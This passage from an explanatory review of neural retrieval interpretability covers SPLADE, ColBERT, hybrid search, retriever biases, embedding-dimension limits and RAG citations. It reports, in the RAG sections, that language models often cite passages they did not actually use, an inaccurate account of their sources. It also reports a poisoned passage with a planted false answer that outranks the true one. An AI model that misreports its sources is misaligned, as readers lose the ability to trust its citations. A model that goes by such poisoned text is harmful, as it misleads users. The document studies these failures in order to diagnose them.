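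The kind of odd word depended on the training data. Models trained on MS MARCO favoured proper names, whereas one trained on Natural Questions favoured Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic characters. In an informal check, Polyakov and colleagues found that "Pedro" could stand for topics related to Latin America. A searcher who saw "Pedro" among the reasons for a result about Peru would probably take it for a mistake, though it may have helped retrieve the result.

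Other researchers treat the odd words as errors to remove. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Self-Improving Sparse Retrieval Through Heuristic Representation Refinement and Representation-Focused Learning*, call the problem "representation hallucination". In their example, the query "Why love The Big Apple?" gets weight on "steve" and "food" but none on "new" or "york". They cleaned up the word lists for the training queries in three ways and trained a new model to produce the cleaned lists. The new model's MRR@10 on MS MARCO was 0.421, against 0.380 for the model they started from. Without the step that deletes irrelevant words, the score fell to 0.407, and the drop on BEIR was larger.

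This can be reconciled with the finding that SPLADE-v3 relies on its odd words, because the two studies tested the deletion of different words. Li and colleagues drop a query word if it has no weight in the model's own lists for the relevant passages. They would keep a comma that the model adds to both the query and the right passage. Their method removes words that contribute nothing to the right match but keeps odd words that work as codes, so the cleaned lists rank better without necessarily being easier to understand.

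### ColBERT: the best match for each query word

ColBERT keeps one embedding per token instead of merging them into one for the whole text. Like a dual encoder, it embeds queries and passages separately. Its scoring rule, MaxSim, then finds the most similar passage token for each query token and adds up these similarities:

score(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the embedding of query token i, and pⱼ that of passage token j. The developers' intuition, according to *ColBERTv2* (2021), is to pair each query token with the passage token most relevant to it in context. For passage B, the similarities might be as follows (the figures are invented):

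| Query word | "extend" | "permit" | "hound" | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "renew" | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| "dog" | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "licence" | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Score | | | | 2.44 |

This table resembles the pair attributions for dual encoders, but those divide up a score after it has been computed, whereas ColBERT computes the table first and adds up its last column to get the score. The table shows which words matched, which explains why the passage appeared. It also shows why one passage ranks above another. If passage A's best matches are 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, A leads B by 0.41, of which "renew" supplies 0.17, "dog" 0.09 and "licence" 0.15. For a passage that the search left out, an engineer can compute the same table and see which query word had no good match.

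The table does not show why "dog" and "hound" have a similarity of 0.85. That number is a dot product of two embeddings, typically with 128 dimensions, so it is as opaque as a dense score but covers a smaller piece of text. The table also can't be used to reliably predict the effect of an edit. Without "hound", the best match for "dog" in the table would be "permit" at 0.22, but removing a word also changes the embeddings of the others, because each embedding depends on context. The finer detail also takes more storage. A 100-token passage needs 12,800 numbers, compared with 1,024 for a typical single embedding.

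Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2020), in *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT*, studied which matches a ColBERT model makes when it reorders BM25's results for 400 queries. They removed one query word at a time from the sum that makes up a document's score and measured how much the ranking changed. Rare words tended to matter more, with a moderate correlation of magnitude 0.4, although the model has no built-in rarity weights. The model also relied more on exact matches for rare words than for common ones, with a correlation of 0.67. In the query "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", an exact match counted most for "hypertrophy" and least for "of".

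The pairings of common words were often strange. In "the symptoms of shingles", the word "of" mostly matched "shingles" in the passages, so a table would credit "of" with points that came from the name of the disease. In "when did family feud come out?", a question about a television show, "come" matched a word that wasn't in the query 97% of the time. Some of these words make sense, such as "released" and perhaps "july", which suggests a date, but "rodgers" is hard to explain. Formal and colleagues suggest that a common word's embedding mostly reflects the words around it. The pairs are therefore easiest to trust for rare words, which tend to affect the ranking most.

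Standard ColBERT also pads short queries with BERT's mask tokens, and each one adds its best match to the score. *Introducing Neural Bag of Whole-Words with ColBERTer* (2022) notes that it is hard to explain reliably to users what a mask token stands for. When Formal and colleagues left out the padding and some other special tokens, MRR@10 fell only from 0.349 to 0.343. A developer who wants readable scores could probably do the same with little loss in ranking quality.

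Plain MaxSim counts every query token equally. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) adds a component with 129 learned numbers that gives each query token an importance weight. A person could read these weights alongside the matches, like BM25's rarity weights, but they are computed from the token's embedding rather than from a count that anyone can repeat.

### Embeddings made of yes/no questions

A more direct way to name the dimensions of an embedding is to define each one by a question. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024), each number in an embedding is a language model's answer to a yes/no question about the text. In an example from *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024), the three questions are whether the text is about AI, whether it is about sports and whether it is about food, so "Apple is a technology company."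 becomes [1, 0, 0].

A person can check these dimensions against the text, unlike SPLADE's words. If the council's system answers "yes" to "Is the text about keeping pets?" for passage C, anyone who reads C can see that the answer is wrong. A weight on "him" can't be checked this way because it isn't a true-or-false statement about the passage.

But a general-purpose embedding usually needs 9,000 to 10,000 questions, according to *LDIR* (2025), because a yes or no carries so little information. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the reading by arranging questions in levels. They grouped 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each cluster into five, and repeated the split twice more. At each level, a language model wrote questions whose answer should be "yes" for texts in one cluster and "no" for texts in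 other clusters. The second level had 861 questions, the third 3,462 and the fourth 13,914.

To explain a search result, a person reads the questions that both the query and the top passage answer with "yes". Oda and colleagues measure the reader's load by the number of these questions. Moving from the third level to the fourth increased the load considerably but improved the results only slightly. They also linked each question to a more general one from the level above, so a program can show one general question in place of several specific ones. This shortened the list without affecting the search, which still uses the specific answers.

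The shorter list of questions can hide the reason for a ranking. Passage A might get a "yes" on a question about pet permits and passage C on one about software, and a program might then replace both with the same general question about licences. The score may also depend on more than the shared answers. If a system compares the answers by cosine, a query with 9 yeses and a passage with 16 that share 6 of them score 6 / (3 × 4), or 0.50. A passage with 36 yeses and the same 6 in common scores 0.33 because it covers more subjects, even though the list of shared questions is identical for both passages.

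The most serious limit is that the answers still depend on a dense encoder. Asking a language model thousands of questions about every passage would cost too much, so Oda and colleagues trained small models to predict the answers from an ordinary dense embedding of the text. In their main results, a predicted probability above 0.3 counts as "yes". They warn that a threshold set too low would produce a "yes" where a person would answer "no". Although the questions are readable, the method doesn't explain why an answer is wrong.

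### Adjusting embeddings for each query

The IMRNNs of Saxena and colleagues, which put their adjustments to dense embeddings into words, first shorten each embedding, for example from 1,024 numbers to 256. A small network then computes a table of numbers W and a list b from the query, and adjusts every passage embedding d:

d′ = W d + b

A second network computes a similar adjustment from each passage and applies the average adjustment to the query. The score is the cosine similarity of the two adjusted embeddings. To describe the change d′ − d in words, a program converts it back to the encoder's original space and lists the vocabulary tokens whose embeddings are closest to it in direction.

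For the question "What currency is used in Mexico?", the results were these:

| Passage | Score before | Score after | Words for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the Mexican peso | 0.94 | 0.87 | "airport", "peso", "Mexico" |
| About weather reports | 0.39 | 0.05 | "raining", "innate", "sky" |

The peso passage rose from second place to first. The method also improved ranking quality on standard tests, raising nDCG on MS MARCO from 0.85 to 0.88 with one of the retrievers. But the words explain the ranking only partly. "Peso" describes the change to a passage whose score fell, so a word's presence does not indicate whether it helped or hurt. The gap between the two passages was 0.55 before the adjustment and 0.82 after it, so about two thirds of the final gap comes from the embeddings, which remain unexplained.

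Saxena and colleagues also list users' ability to inspect W and b directly as an advantage. With 256 dimensions, these contain 65,792 numbers for each query, so being able to inspect them does not make them interpretable. The researchers acknowledge that words such as "innate" are noise, that readers often need a filter, and that nobody has a systematic way to identify the false ones. Their evidence for the words consists of examples, and they did not edit a passage to test whether "peso" mattered. The method also has to process every passage in the collection, which could make it slow on very large collections.

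### Hybrid search explains one half

Hybrid search keeps a fully readable method and adds an unreadable one. Suppose the council uses reciprocal rank fusion (the sum of 1/(k + rank) over the two lists) to merge the results of BM25 with a stemmer, which ranked C above A and did not find B, and the dense retriever that ranked A, B and C in that order. With k set to 60, a common choice, the result is:

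| Passage | Keyword rank | Dense rank | Calculation | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 | 0.03252 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 | 0.03227 |
| B | None | 2 | 1/62 | 0.01613 |

Anyone can check this arithmetic, and BM25's sums explain the keyword ranks completely, but the dense ranks have no such explanation and can decide the order. If the council switches to the newer dense model from the earlier example, which ranks B above A and leaves C last, A's score becomes 1/62 + 1/62, or 0.032258, just below C's 0.032266. C, the software page, moves to the top although neither its own ranks nor any BM25 score has changed, so an engineer who looked only at the keyword half would not find the cause.

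Fusion also discards some of the readable detail in BM25 scores, because it uses only their ranks. C's lead over A in the keyword list was 1.51 points, but a lead of 0.01 would have given the same fused score. An edit to a passage has an effect through the keyword half only if it changes a rank. The engineer can predict from the BM25 sums that A would take first place in the keyword list if the council used "renew" three times in it. But the edit would also change A's embedding, so the engineer would still have to run the dense retriever to learn A's final position.

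The dense retriever, the unexplained half, also supplies many of the results, because dense and keyword lists often overlap little. The passages that only the dense retriever finds, such as B, are the main reason to add one. A results page could at least show each passage's rank in both lists, so that a searcher knows which method found it. For B, the page would show that the keyword search missed it and the dense retriever ranked it second, but it would not explain that rank.

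## Failures that the score does not reveal

An unexplained rank matters mainly when the ranking is bad and someone has to find the fault. The similarity score gives no clue, because a poor result has a score just as a good one does, and a missing passage just has a lower score. Researchers have therefore looked for failures by testing retrievers on passages whose correct order they already knew.

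### Short, early and repeated

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles annotated with facts such as where a person studied. They turned the facts into questions using templates, so they knew which sentence held each answer. For each experiment they built 250 pairs of passages that differed in one respect, then had six dense retrievers score both passages against the question.

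| Bias | Passage that tended to score higher | Passage that tended to score lower |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Only the sentence with the answer | The same sentence followed by more of the article |
| Position | The answer sentence at the start | The answer sentence at the end |
| Literal match | The name as the question has it ("Seyhun") | A longer form of the name ("Houshang Seyhoun") |
| Repetition | The answer sentence and two others that name the subject | The answer sentence and two others that do not |

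Both passages contain the answer in all four comparisons. To check that the differences were not chance, the researchers computed a paired t-statistic, where N is the number of pairs:

t = average difference in score / (standard deviation of the differences / √N)

With 250 pairs, a t statistic above 1.97 would be unlikely to arise by chance. In the comparison of short names with long ones, t was 14.37 for one version of the retriever Contriever and 16.62 for Dragon+, one of the two strongest of the six retrievers on ordinary questions. A high t indicates a consistent difference, but not necessarily one large enough to change many rankings.

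A fifth comparison replaced the answer sentence with one that named the subject but did not answer the question. Most of the retrievers gave the passage with the answer a higher score, but often less consistently than they gave higher scores to short passages or matching names. The version of Contriever trained without labelled data tended to score the passage without the answer higher.

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the biases in pairs of passages. One passage, the foil, gave the subject's name twice and included a sentence about the subject that did not answer the question. The other had the answer sentence between two copies of the same four unrelated sentences. For a question about who publishes the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil included a sentence about the game's mixed reviews, while the other passage contained the publisher's name amid text about a town in Nigeria.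 The six dense retrievers scored the passage with the answer higher than the foil in 0.4% to 2.4% of the 250 pairs. The figure was 7.6% for ColBERT and 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, a much larger dense retriever trained for reasoning.

This test is deliberately hard. Few real passages place an answer in text about an unrelated town, and a system that returned both passages would still provide the answer. But real collections have short pages that repeat a name but give little information, and a badly placed chunk boundary can leave an answer among sentences on another subject.

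### The same fault in BM25

The experiments did not include BM25, but its formula suggests that it would have failed many of the same pairs, because it raises scores for repeated query words and lowers them for long passages. Suppose one of the council's 20 passages that mention "dog" is a stub: "Dog licence. Dog licence. A dog licence is a card." The stub has ten words and does not mention renewal. At the usual settings, it scores 12.05 (7.57 for "dog" and 4.48 for "licence"), while Passage A, which explains how to renew a licence, scores 11.95.

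An engineer can see from the BM25 sum that the stub leads only because it is short. With the same word counts and an average length, it would score 9.72 and lose its lead. The engineer can also calculate in advance that another common pair of settings, k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, would put A ahead by 11.44 to 9.86. BM25 has no position bias because it ignores word order.

If a dense retriever scored the stub 0.86 and A 0.84, the engineer would have to guess what to test. They could lengthen the stub and embed it again to check one guess, or remove a repetition to check another. Even if a guess were correct, no setting would fix the problem, because the bias is in the trained weights.

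Such failures can still be diagnosed with enough effort. Before designing their experiments, Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 retrieval errors, using DecompX to divide dense scores among pairs of tokens. They attributed 33 of the errors at least partly to long passages and 11 to names that did not match exactly. The token amnesia that Ram and colleagues found is a similar diagnosis. Both diagnoses required a separate explanation method and a dataset with the right passages already marked, and the operator of an ordinary search page usually has neither.

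### When the passage reaches a generator

Fayyaz and colleagues tested how these biases affect a RAG system by giving passages to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and asking them the questions. With the passage that contained the answer, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o mini 88.0%. With the foil, the models were slightly less accurate than with no passage at all.

They also made a poisoned version of the foil by adding a sentence with a plausible wrong answer, for example that Electronic Arts published the game. Five of the six dense retrievers scored the poisoned passage above the one with the right answer in every pair, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of pairs. They report a 34% drop in performance compared with giving no document. This figure applies to passages with a planted falsehood, not to every passage a biased retriever might return.

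Neither kind of score measures truth. BM25 would also give the poisoned passage points for its words, and "Electronic Arts" would barely lower its score. Developers often build dense retrievers from language models that have absorbed many facts, but Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) compared 12 embedding models with the language models behind them and found that every embedding model was markedly less accurate on a test of factual knowledge.

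### Removing a bias or hiding it

Many RAG systems have a language model rewrite the question before the search. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this removes the four biases. They used 200 pairs for each bias and six retrievers, five of them dense and one a version of ColBERT, which makes 24 combinations of bias and retriever. Besides plain rewording, they tried HyDE and Query2Doc, in which a language model writes a passage that might answer the question. HyDE searches with the embedding of that passage, while Query2Doc adds the passage to the original question.

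| Method | Average size of t | Significant biases (of 24) | Foil pairs right, COCO-DR retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 8.72 | 21 | 2.0% |
| Rewording | 4.02 | 13 | 3.6% |
| HyDE | 6.95 | 20 | 20.0% |
| Query2Doc | 6.15 | 16 | 18.0% |
| HyDE, language model trained on the article | 6.78 | 19 | 26.0% |

Rewording reduced t by 54%, more than any other method, but it barely helped on the foil pairs, where the biases act together. t can fall even if the bias does not, because it is the average score difference divided by its standard error. Suppose a retriever scores short passages higher by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08 over 200 pairs. Then t is 8.8. If rewording makes the scores noisier and doubles the standard deviation to 0.16, t falls to 4.4, although the average advantage of short passages is still 0.05.

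Goyal and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how closely the scores followed surface features such as a passage's length or the position of the answer. After rewording, the correlation with position was 373% stronger, though it started at only 0.11, and the correlation with repeated query words was 112% stronger. The made-up passages roughly halved the correlation with length and weakened the correlation with shared words. No method reduced the correlation with repeated query words.

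The results also varied between retrievers. Query2Doc lowered the average t of one Dragon model from 10.72 to 4.58 but raised COCO-DR's from 4.09 to 7.89, even as COCO-DR's results on the foil pairs improved. No method got more than 5.2% right on the two other retrievers that Goyal and colleagues tested with the foils. The best figure in the table, 26.0%, is also optimistic, because the language model had first trained on the article the question was about. An engineer who looked only at t could choose a method that hides the bias.

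### How much one embedding can separate

Better training might remove these biases. Weller and colleagues looked for a limit that no training can remove, namely how many different sets of documents a list of d numbers can separate. Suppose a collection has n documents, and that for every possible set of k documents some query should score all k of them above all the others, by a gap of at least 2γ. All embeddings have length 1. The number γ is the margin, and the theorem says:

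d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof compares two queries that call for different sets:

1. Some document i belongs only to the first set, and some document j only to the second.
2. The first query has to score i above j by at least 2γ, and the second has to score j above i by as much. Both can hold only if the two query embeddings are at least 2γ apart.
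3. Balls of radius γ around all the query embeddings therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ.
4. In d dimensions, a ball's volume grows with the d-th power of its radius, so there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ balls. If there are more sets than that, some of them have no query.

With a margin of 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, an embedding model would need at least 3,296 dimensions to retrieve every possible set of 1,000 documents from a million, and at least 10 to retrieve every possible pair from 100,000.

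The researchers then built LIMIT, the test with questions of the form "who likes X?". They chose 46 profiles because these form 1,035 pairs, just over 1,000, and gave each of 1,000 pairs one thing that only those two people like. Each question thus has exactly two right answers. The full version adds about 49,950 profiles that answer none of the questions. The table gives recall as a percentage, at each model's full embedding size:

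| Retriever | BEIR score | 46 profiles, recall@2 | 50,000 profiles, recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 62.8 | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding | 62.7 | 33.7 | 10.0 |
| GritLM | 57.4 | 38.4 | 12.9 |
| Promptriever | 56.4 | 54.3 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one embedding per token) | – | 83.5 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | – | 97.8 | 93.6 |

The two embedding models with the best BEIR scores did worse than GritLM and Promptriever on LIMIT, and a developer who chose a retriever by its benchmark average would have had no warning of this.

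BM25 does well because the question and the right profile share the exact words. When synonyms replaced those words, BM25 fell below most of the embedding models. Qwen3 lost a much smaller share of its score, but it started with a much lower one.

### Why the theorem does not explain the test

Each LIMIT query has two relevant documents, and for pairs the theorem requires very few dimensions. The models have between 1,024 and 4,096. Weller and colleagues found that 12 were enough for the 46 profiles when a program adjusted the embeddings directly, without a neural network. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proves that 2k + 1 dimensions suffice if no query has more than k relevant documents. For LIMIT that means five dimensions, however large the collection.

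The construction is simple enough to follow for k = 1, where it needs three dimensions. Number the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give document j the embedding (1, j, j²). The query that should find document 3 gets the coefficients of a curve that is above zero only between 2.5 and 3.5:

−(x − 2.5)(x − 3.5) = −8.75 + 6x − x²

The query's embedding is (−8.75, 6, −1). Its dot product with document 3 is −8.75 + 18 − 9 = 0.25. Documents 2 and 4 both score −0.75, and every other document scores even lower, so document 3 ranks first. For larger k, the curve has more bends and each embedding has 2k + 1 numbers.

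This construction runs into rounding errors when the numbers get large. For document 1,000, it gives dot products of 0.25 for the right document and −0.75 for its neighbours. But the embeddings have magnitudes of about a million, and scaling them to length 1 shrinks the gap between the two scores to about a trillionth. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers hold about seven significant digits, so rounding would destroy the ranking.

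The theorem and the reply can both be right because the theorem assumes a margin, and the construction with 2k + 1 dimensions has almost none. Weller and colleagues left out the margin in the first version of their work, and they now acknowledge that without it the required dimension depends only on k. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) works out the cases in between. For k relevant documents per query, the best possible margin is about 1/(2√k), or 0.35 when k = 2. An embedding can come close to it with a number of dimensions proportional to k × ln n, where n is the number of documents in the collection, so squaring n only doubles the dimensions needed. With a good margin, small edits to a document or coarse rounding of its embedding are also less likely to change the results.

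A shortage of dimensions is therefore a poor explanation for the failure on LIMIT, though it can be an obstacle elsewhere. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) describes a pattern of relevance that grows with a number m. To represent it with single embeddings, the number of dimensions must grow exponentially with m, even if no margin is required. Because 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough when each query has at most k relevant documents, some queries in that pattern must have a number of relevant documents that also grows exponentially with m.

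### What else goes wrong on LIMIT

Training may not find good embeddings even when there are enough dimensions. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (2026) calls geometric capacity "only a ceiling". Bangachev and colleagues found that a contrastive loss like the one most text retrievers use needed many more dimensions to reach any margin than a loss computed separately for each query-document pair.

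Archish S and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to unfamiliar material, since few real documents are lists of 48 unrelated things. They trained a small Qwen3 model on 848 other questions of the same kind, and its recall@10 on the test rose from about 1% to 40%. Weller and colleagues had reached only 2.8% with a different model and training set.

Part of this gain may be an artefact, because all the right answers are among the same 46 profiles. After training, recall@50 was 100%, but a model that had only learned to put those 46 first, in random order, would also have a recall@50 of 100%, with a recall@10 of 22%. When the researchers trained on 800 of the 1,000 test questions and tested on the other 200, recall@50 was 100% and recall@10 was 18%, no better than such a model. A fairer test was to train on a new collection, where other profiles held the answers. This gave a recall@10 of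 39% and a recall@50 of 74%, so training does help, although the training questions were the same as the test questions.

The training also made the model worse at ordinary search, and its recall@100 on MS MARCO fell from 63% to 38%. After the same kind of training, GTE-ModernColBERT reached 100% on LIMIT and lost about one point on MS MARCO.

The size of the collection adds another problem, which researchers call drowning. Archish S and colleagues measure how far a relevant document stands out from the irrelevant ones:

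G = (average score of relevant documents − average score of irrelevant documents) / standard deviation of the irrelevant scores

In a simplified model, each thing a person likes has a random direction, and the embedding of that person's profile is the sum of those directions. For a question about one thing, the right profile typically scores about √(d / n) standard deviations above the average irrelevant one, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of things in the profile. With 512 dimensions and 48 things, this gap is 3.3. If the irrelevant scores follow a bell curve, about one irrelevant profile in 1,800 scores above a typical right one. A collection of 1,000 profiles would usually have none of these, but a collection of 50,000 would have about 27. The right profile's score is the same in both collections, so it doesn't show how many wrong profiles rank above it. On real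 text, mixing a million MS MARCO passages into the SciFact collection lowered recall@10 by roughly 20%.

### Capacity is not readability

LIMIT measures what a retriever can find, not whether people can understand its scores, and a retriever can do well on one without the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the 46-profile test as a reranker, although its calculations are at least as hard to read as a dot product. BM25 found little on the synonym version, although its sums were still fully readable. A complete explanation of every Qwen3 score would not have improved the model's recall.

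Misses on this test are harder to explain for a dense retriever than for BM25. Suppose someone asks who likes glasses, and the right profile says "spectacles". BM25 gives that profile no points for "glasses", so an engineer who checks the score can see the cause at once and add the synonym. If a dense retriever leaves out a profile that says "glasses", the engineer can see only that the profile scored lower than the hundredth result. The cause could be the 47 other things in the profile, the size of the collection or a pattern in the training data.

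| What goes wrong | What the BM25 sum shows | What the dense score shows |
|---|---|---|
| The answer uses other words | No points for the missing words | A lower number |
| A short, repetitive page wins | Points from word counts and length | A higher number |
| The answer comes late in the passage | Nothing, as position has no effect | A lower number |
| New passages crowd out the answer | New rarity weights, or rivals with the same words | The same number at a lower rank |
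| The top passage is false | Nothing | Nothing |

Running keyword search alongside the dense retriever would reveal some dense misses, because a program could flag passages that contain every query word but that the dense retriever ranks low. This check would catch most failures on LIMIT, but on ordinary text it would also flag many passages like C, which contain the words but don't answer the question, so a person would still have to read the flagged passages.

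### Would a searcher notice?

None of these experiments showed people the results, so they did not measure how often searchers notice either kind of failure. Most people would take an empty page as a reason to try other words, but a dense retriever, unlike a keyword engine, usually returns results whatever the query.

When the results page is full, both failures are easy to overlook. The resident who searches for "renew dog licence" with BM25 sees A and C and has no reason to suspect that B exists. But a searcher who does suspect a missing page has a clearer next step with BM25 than with a dense retriever. Participants in the survey by Thomas and colleagues understood that wording affects web rankings, and a resident who knows this might try "permit" or "hound" and find B. Rewording can also change a dense ranking, but a searcher has no simple rule for choosing the new words. Adding a name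 that matches the page might help, and so might lengthening the question, but the results of Goyal and colleagues suggest that the effect would depend on the retriever.

In a RAG system, the searcher may not see the retrieved passages. When GPT-4o had only the foil, it sometimes replied that the document did not provide the information. That reply is useful, but the searcher could not tell from it whether the collection lacked the answer or the retriever had missed it. With the poisoned passage, the searcher would get a definite wrong answer that the passage supports.

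## Does retrieval-augmented generation only move the opacity?

Developers often recommend RAG because it makes a language model's answers inspectable. Instead of trusting whatever the model learned in training, a reader can open the passages behind the answer. A common objection runs as follows:

1. RAG counts as inspectable because a reader can see the passages behind an answer.
2. The retriever decides which passages those are.
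3. Nobody can read a neural retriever's reasons for its choice.
4. The passages on display do not show what the retriever left out.

If all four claims are true, RAG has only moved the opaque decision from the generator to the retriever, and a reader who checks the sources does so after that decision has been made. *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (Saxena and Gaur, 2026) makes the broader complaint that the retriever, the reranker and the generator are all closed boxes, so developers can't find out why a document ranked where it did, and users can't verify which passages shaped the answer. The first three claims need correcting, although the corrections don't always make RAG look more inspectable. The fourth is true, but it matters less if an operator can look for the missing passages in other ways.

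### Are the cited passages the ones the generator used?

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also helped to cause the statement. A model can name Berlin as the capital of Germany from its training alone, then cite a passage that happens to support the answer. That citation is correct but not faithful, and the paper calls this post-rationalisation. It estimates that up to 57% of the citations tested were post-rationalised.

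Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with better controls. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered questions from five passages and put one citation after each sentence. A program then copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer onto the end of a passage that the sentence had not cited, and the model answered again. In one case, the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary.

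The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 2.9% on a set about web pages. Raw counts can mislead without controls. In another version of the test, the program added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage in 79% to 90% of cases with the added words and every time without them, so the high rate is not evidence that the words attracted citations. The earlier figure of 57% came from a test without such controls, so it is not comparable with these.

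Training a model to answer correctly does not seem to fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's, and the experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often a statement comes from the model's memory although the passages contain the same fact. They took a number, often a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, and a model that still gave the original number had relied on memory. The table shows four of their six models:

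| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Passage answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The models cited sources about as readily when they answered from memory as when they used the passages. The rates depend on the test. When the false year was 2 to 5 years from the true one instead of 18 to 40, the rate for the largest Qwen model fell from 13.3% to 8.5%. An early version of the experiment gave rates about twice as high because the program had changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". The largest model also objected to the false number in about a quarter of cases, reporting what the passage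 contained and adding that the source seemed wrong. It had 14 billion parameters, and the rates for today's leading models may be quite different.

Abbas and colleagues found that programs that check whether a passage supports a statement could not tell which answers came from the model's memory. In the experiment this was a weakness of the checkers, since the altered passages contradicted those answers. In ordinary use the passages are unaltered, and a passage that agrees with the model's memory does support the answer. Even a perfect checker then couldn't tell where the answer came from by comparing the two texts.

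van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal numbers from one run to the other to see which of them changed the decision to cite. That decision relied heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal numbers at the point where it wrote the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected. They conclude that the citation may come from a shortcut that runs alongside the answering process. The result covers one model and simple questions about single facts.

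A reader who opens a correct but unfaithful citation can still check whether the passage supports the answer, which is most of what the council's resident needs. An engineer loses more, because if the answer about licence fees came from the model's memory, correcting the cited page might not correct the answer. Answers from memory can also hide a failed search, because they may look the same whether or not the retriever found the right page.

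### Do readers check?

Inspection also requires someone to open the sources, and few people do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. On pages where Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to those pages and 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

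People check citations a little more often in experiments. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot questions and rated how much they trusted each answer. Of the 1,976 answers with citations, they used the mouse to check the citations in 193, or about 10%. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of each chatbot's references, but their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5.

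Citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant or broken. Ding and colleagues gave some participants links taken at random from other people's questions. These participants trusted the answers less than those who saw relevant links, but more than those who saw none. In a larger experiment with 4,927 American adults, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) found that reference links raised trust by about the same amount whether they were valid or broken.

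These studies involved everyday questions or low stakes, whereas auditors and patent examiners have more reason to open the sources. For them, RAG is a real improvement over a language model without sources. Most other readers treat the links more as a sign of quality than as a way to check the answer, so their complaints are unlikely to reveal a poor choice of passages.

### What the generator adds

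In many systems, a language model writes the search query and chooses which results to cite, so the sources behind an answer don't depend on the retriever alone. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser. They asked GPT-5.5 in Instant mode 80 questions, 20 times each. None of its searches used the user's exact words, and for questions in Chinese, about 70% of runs searched only in English.

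On average, each run retrieved 23.5 main candidate pages and cited 6.5, counting supporting pages attached to a cited source. Two runs of the same question shared few candidates (average Jaccard similarity 0.29). A reader who sees only the links therefore doesn't learn what the model searched for, which pages it retrieved but didn't cite, or what another run would have found. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) also warns against treating the displayed citations as a complete record of what a system retrieved.

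This weakens the case for keyword search as a remedy. If ChatGPT ranked pages by BM25, anyone with the word counts could check why a page matched the query, but a language model would still have written the query for reasons nobody can inspect.

The generator may also ignore the passages. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) gave models passages containing deliberately false statements and asked them to answer as the passages did. Llama 3.1 gave the passages' answer to 49.0% of questions that needed one fact, and to 22.5% of questions that needed several facts and involved more than one false statement. A differently worded prompt raised these figures to 67.4% and 57.3%. These results suggest much heavier reliance on memory than the 15.7% that Abbas and colleagues found for the same model. But the prompts, questions and scoring all differed, and the scores may be lower partly because the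 test required an exact match and so rejected answers worded differently.

RAG adds an opaque retriever and leaves the generator as opaque as before, so it does not move the opacity from one component to another. However, the text that passes between the two is readable. An operator who stores the generator's whole prompt knows every passage that could have influenced the answer, although not which ones did.

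### Finding what the retriever left out

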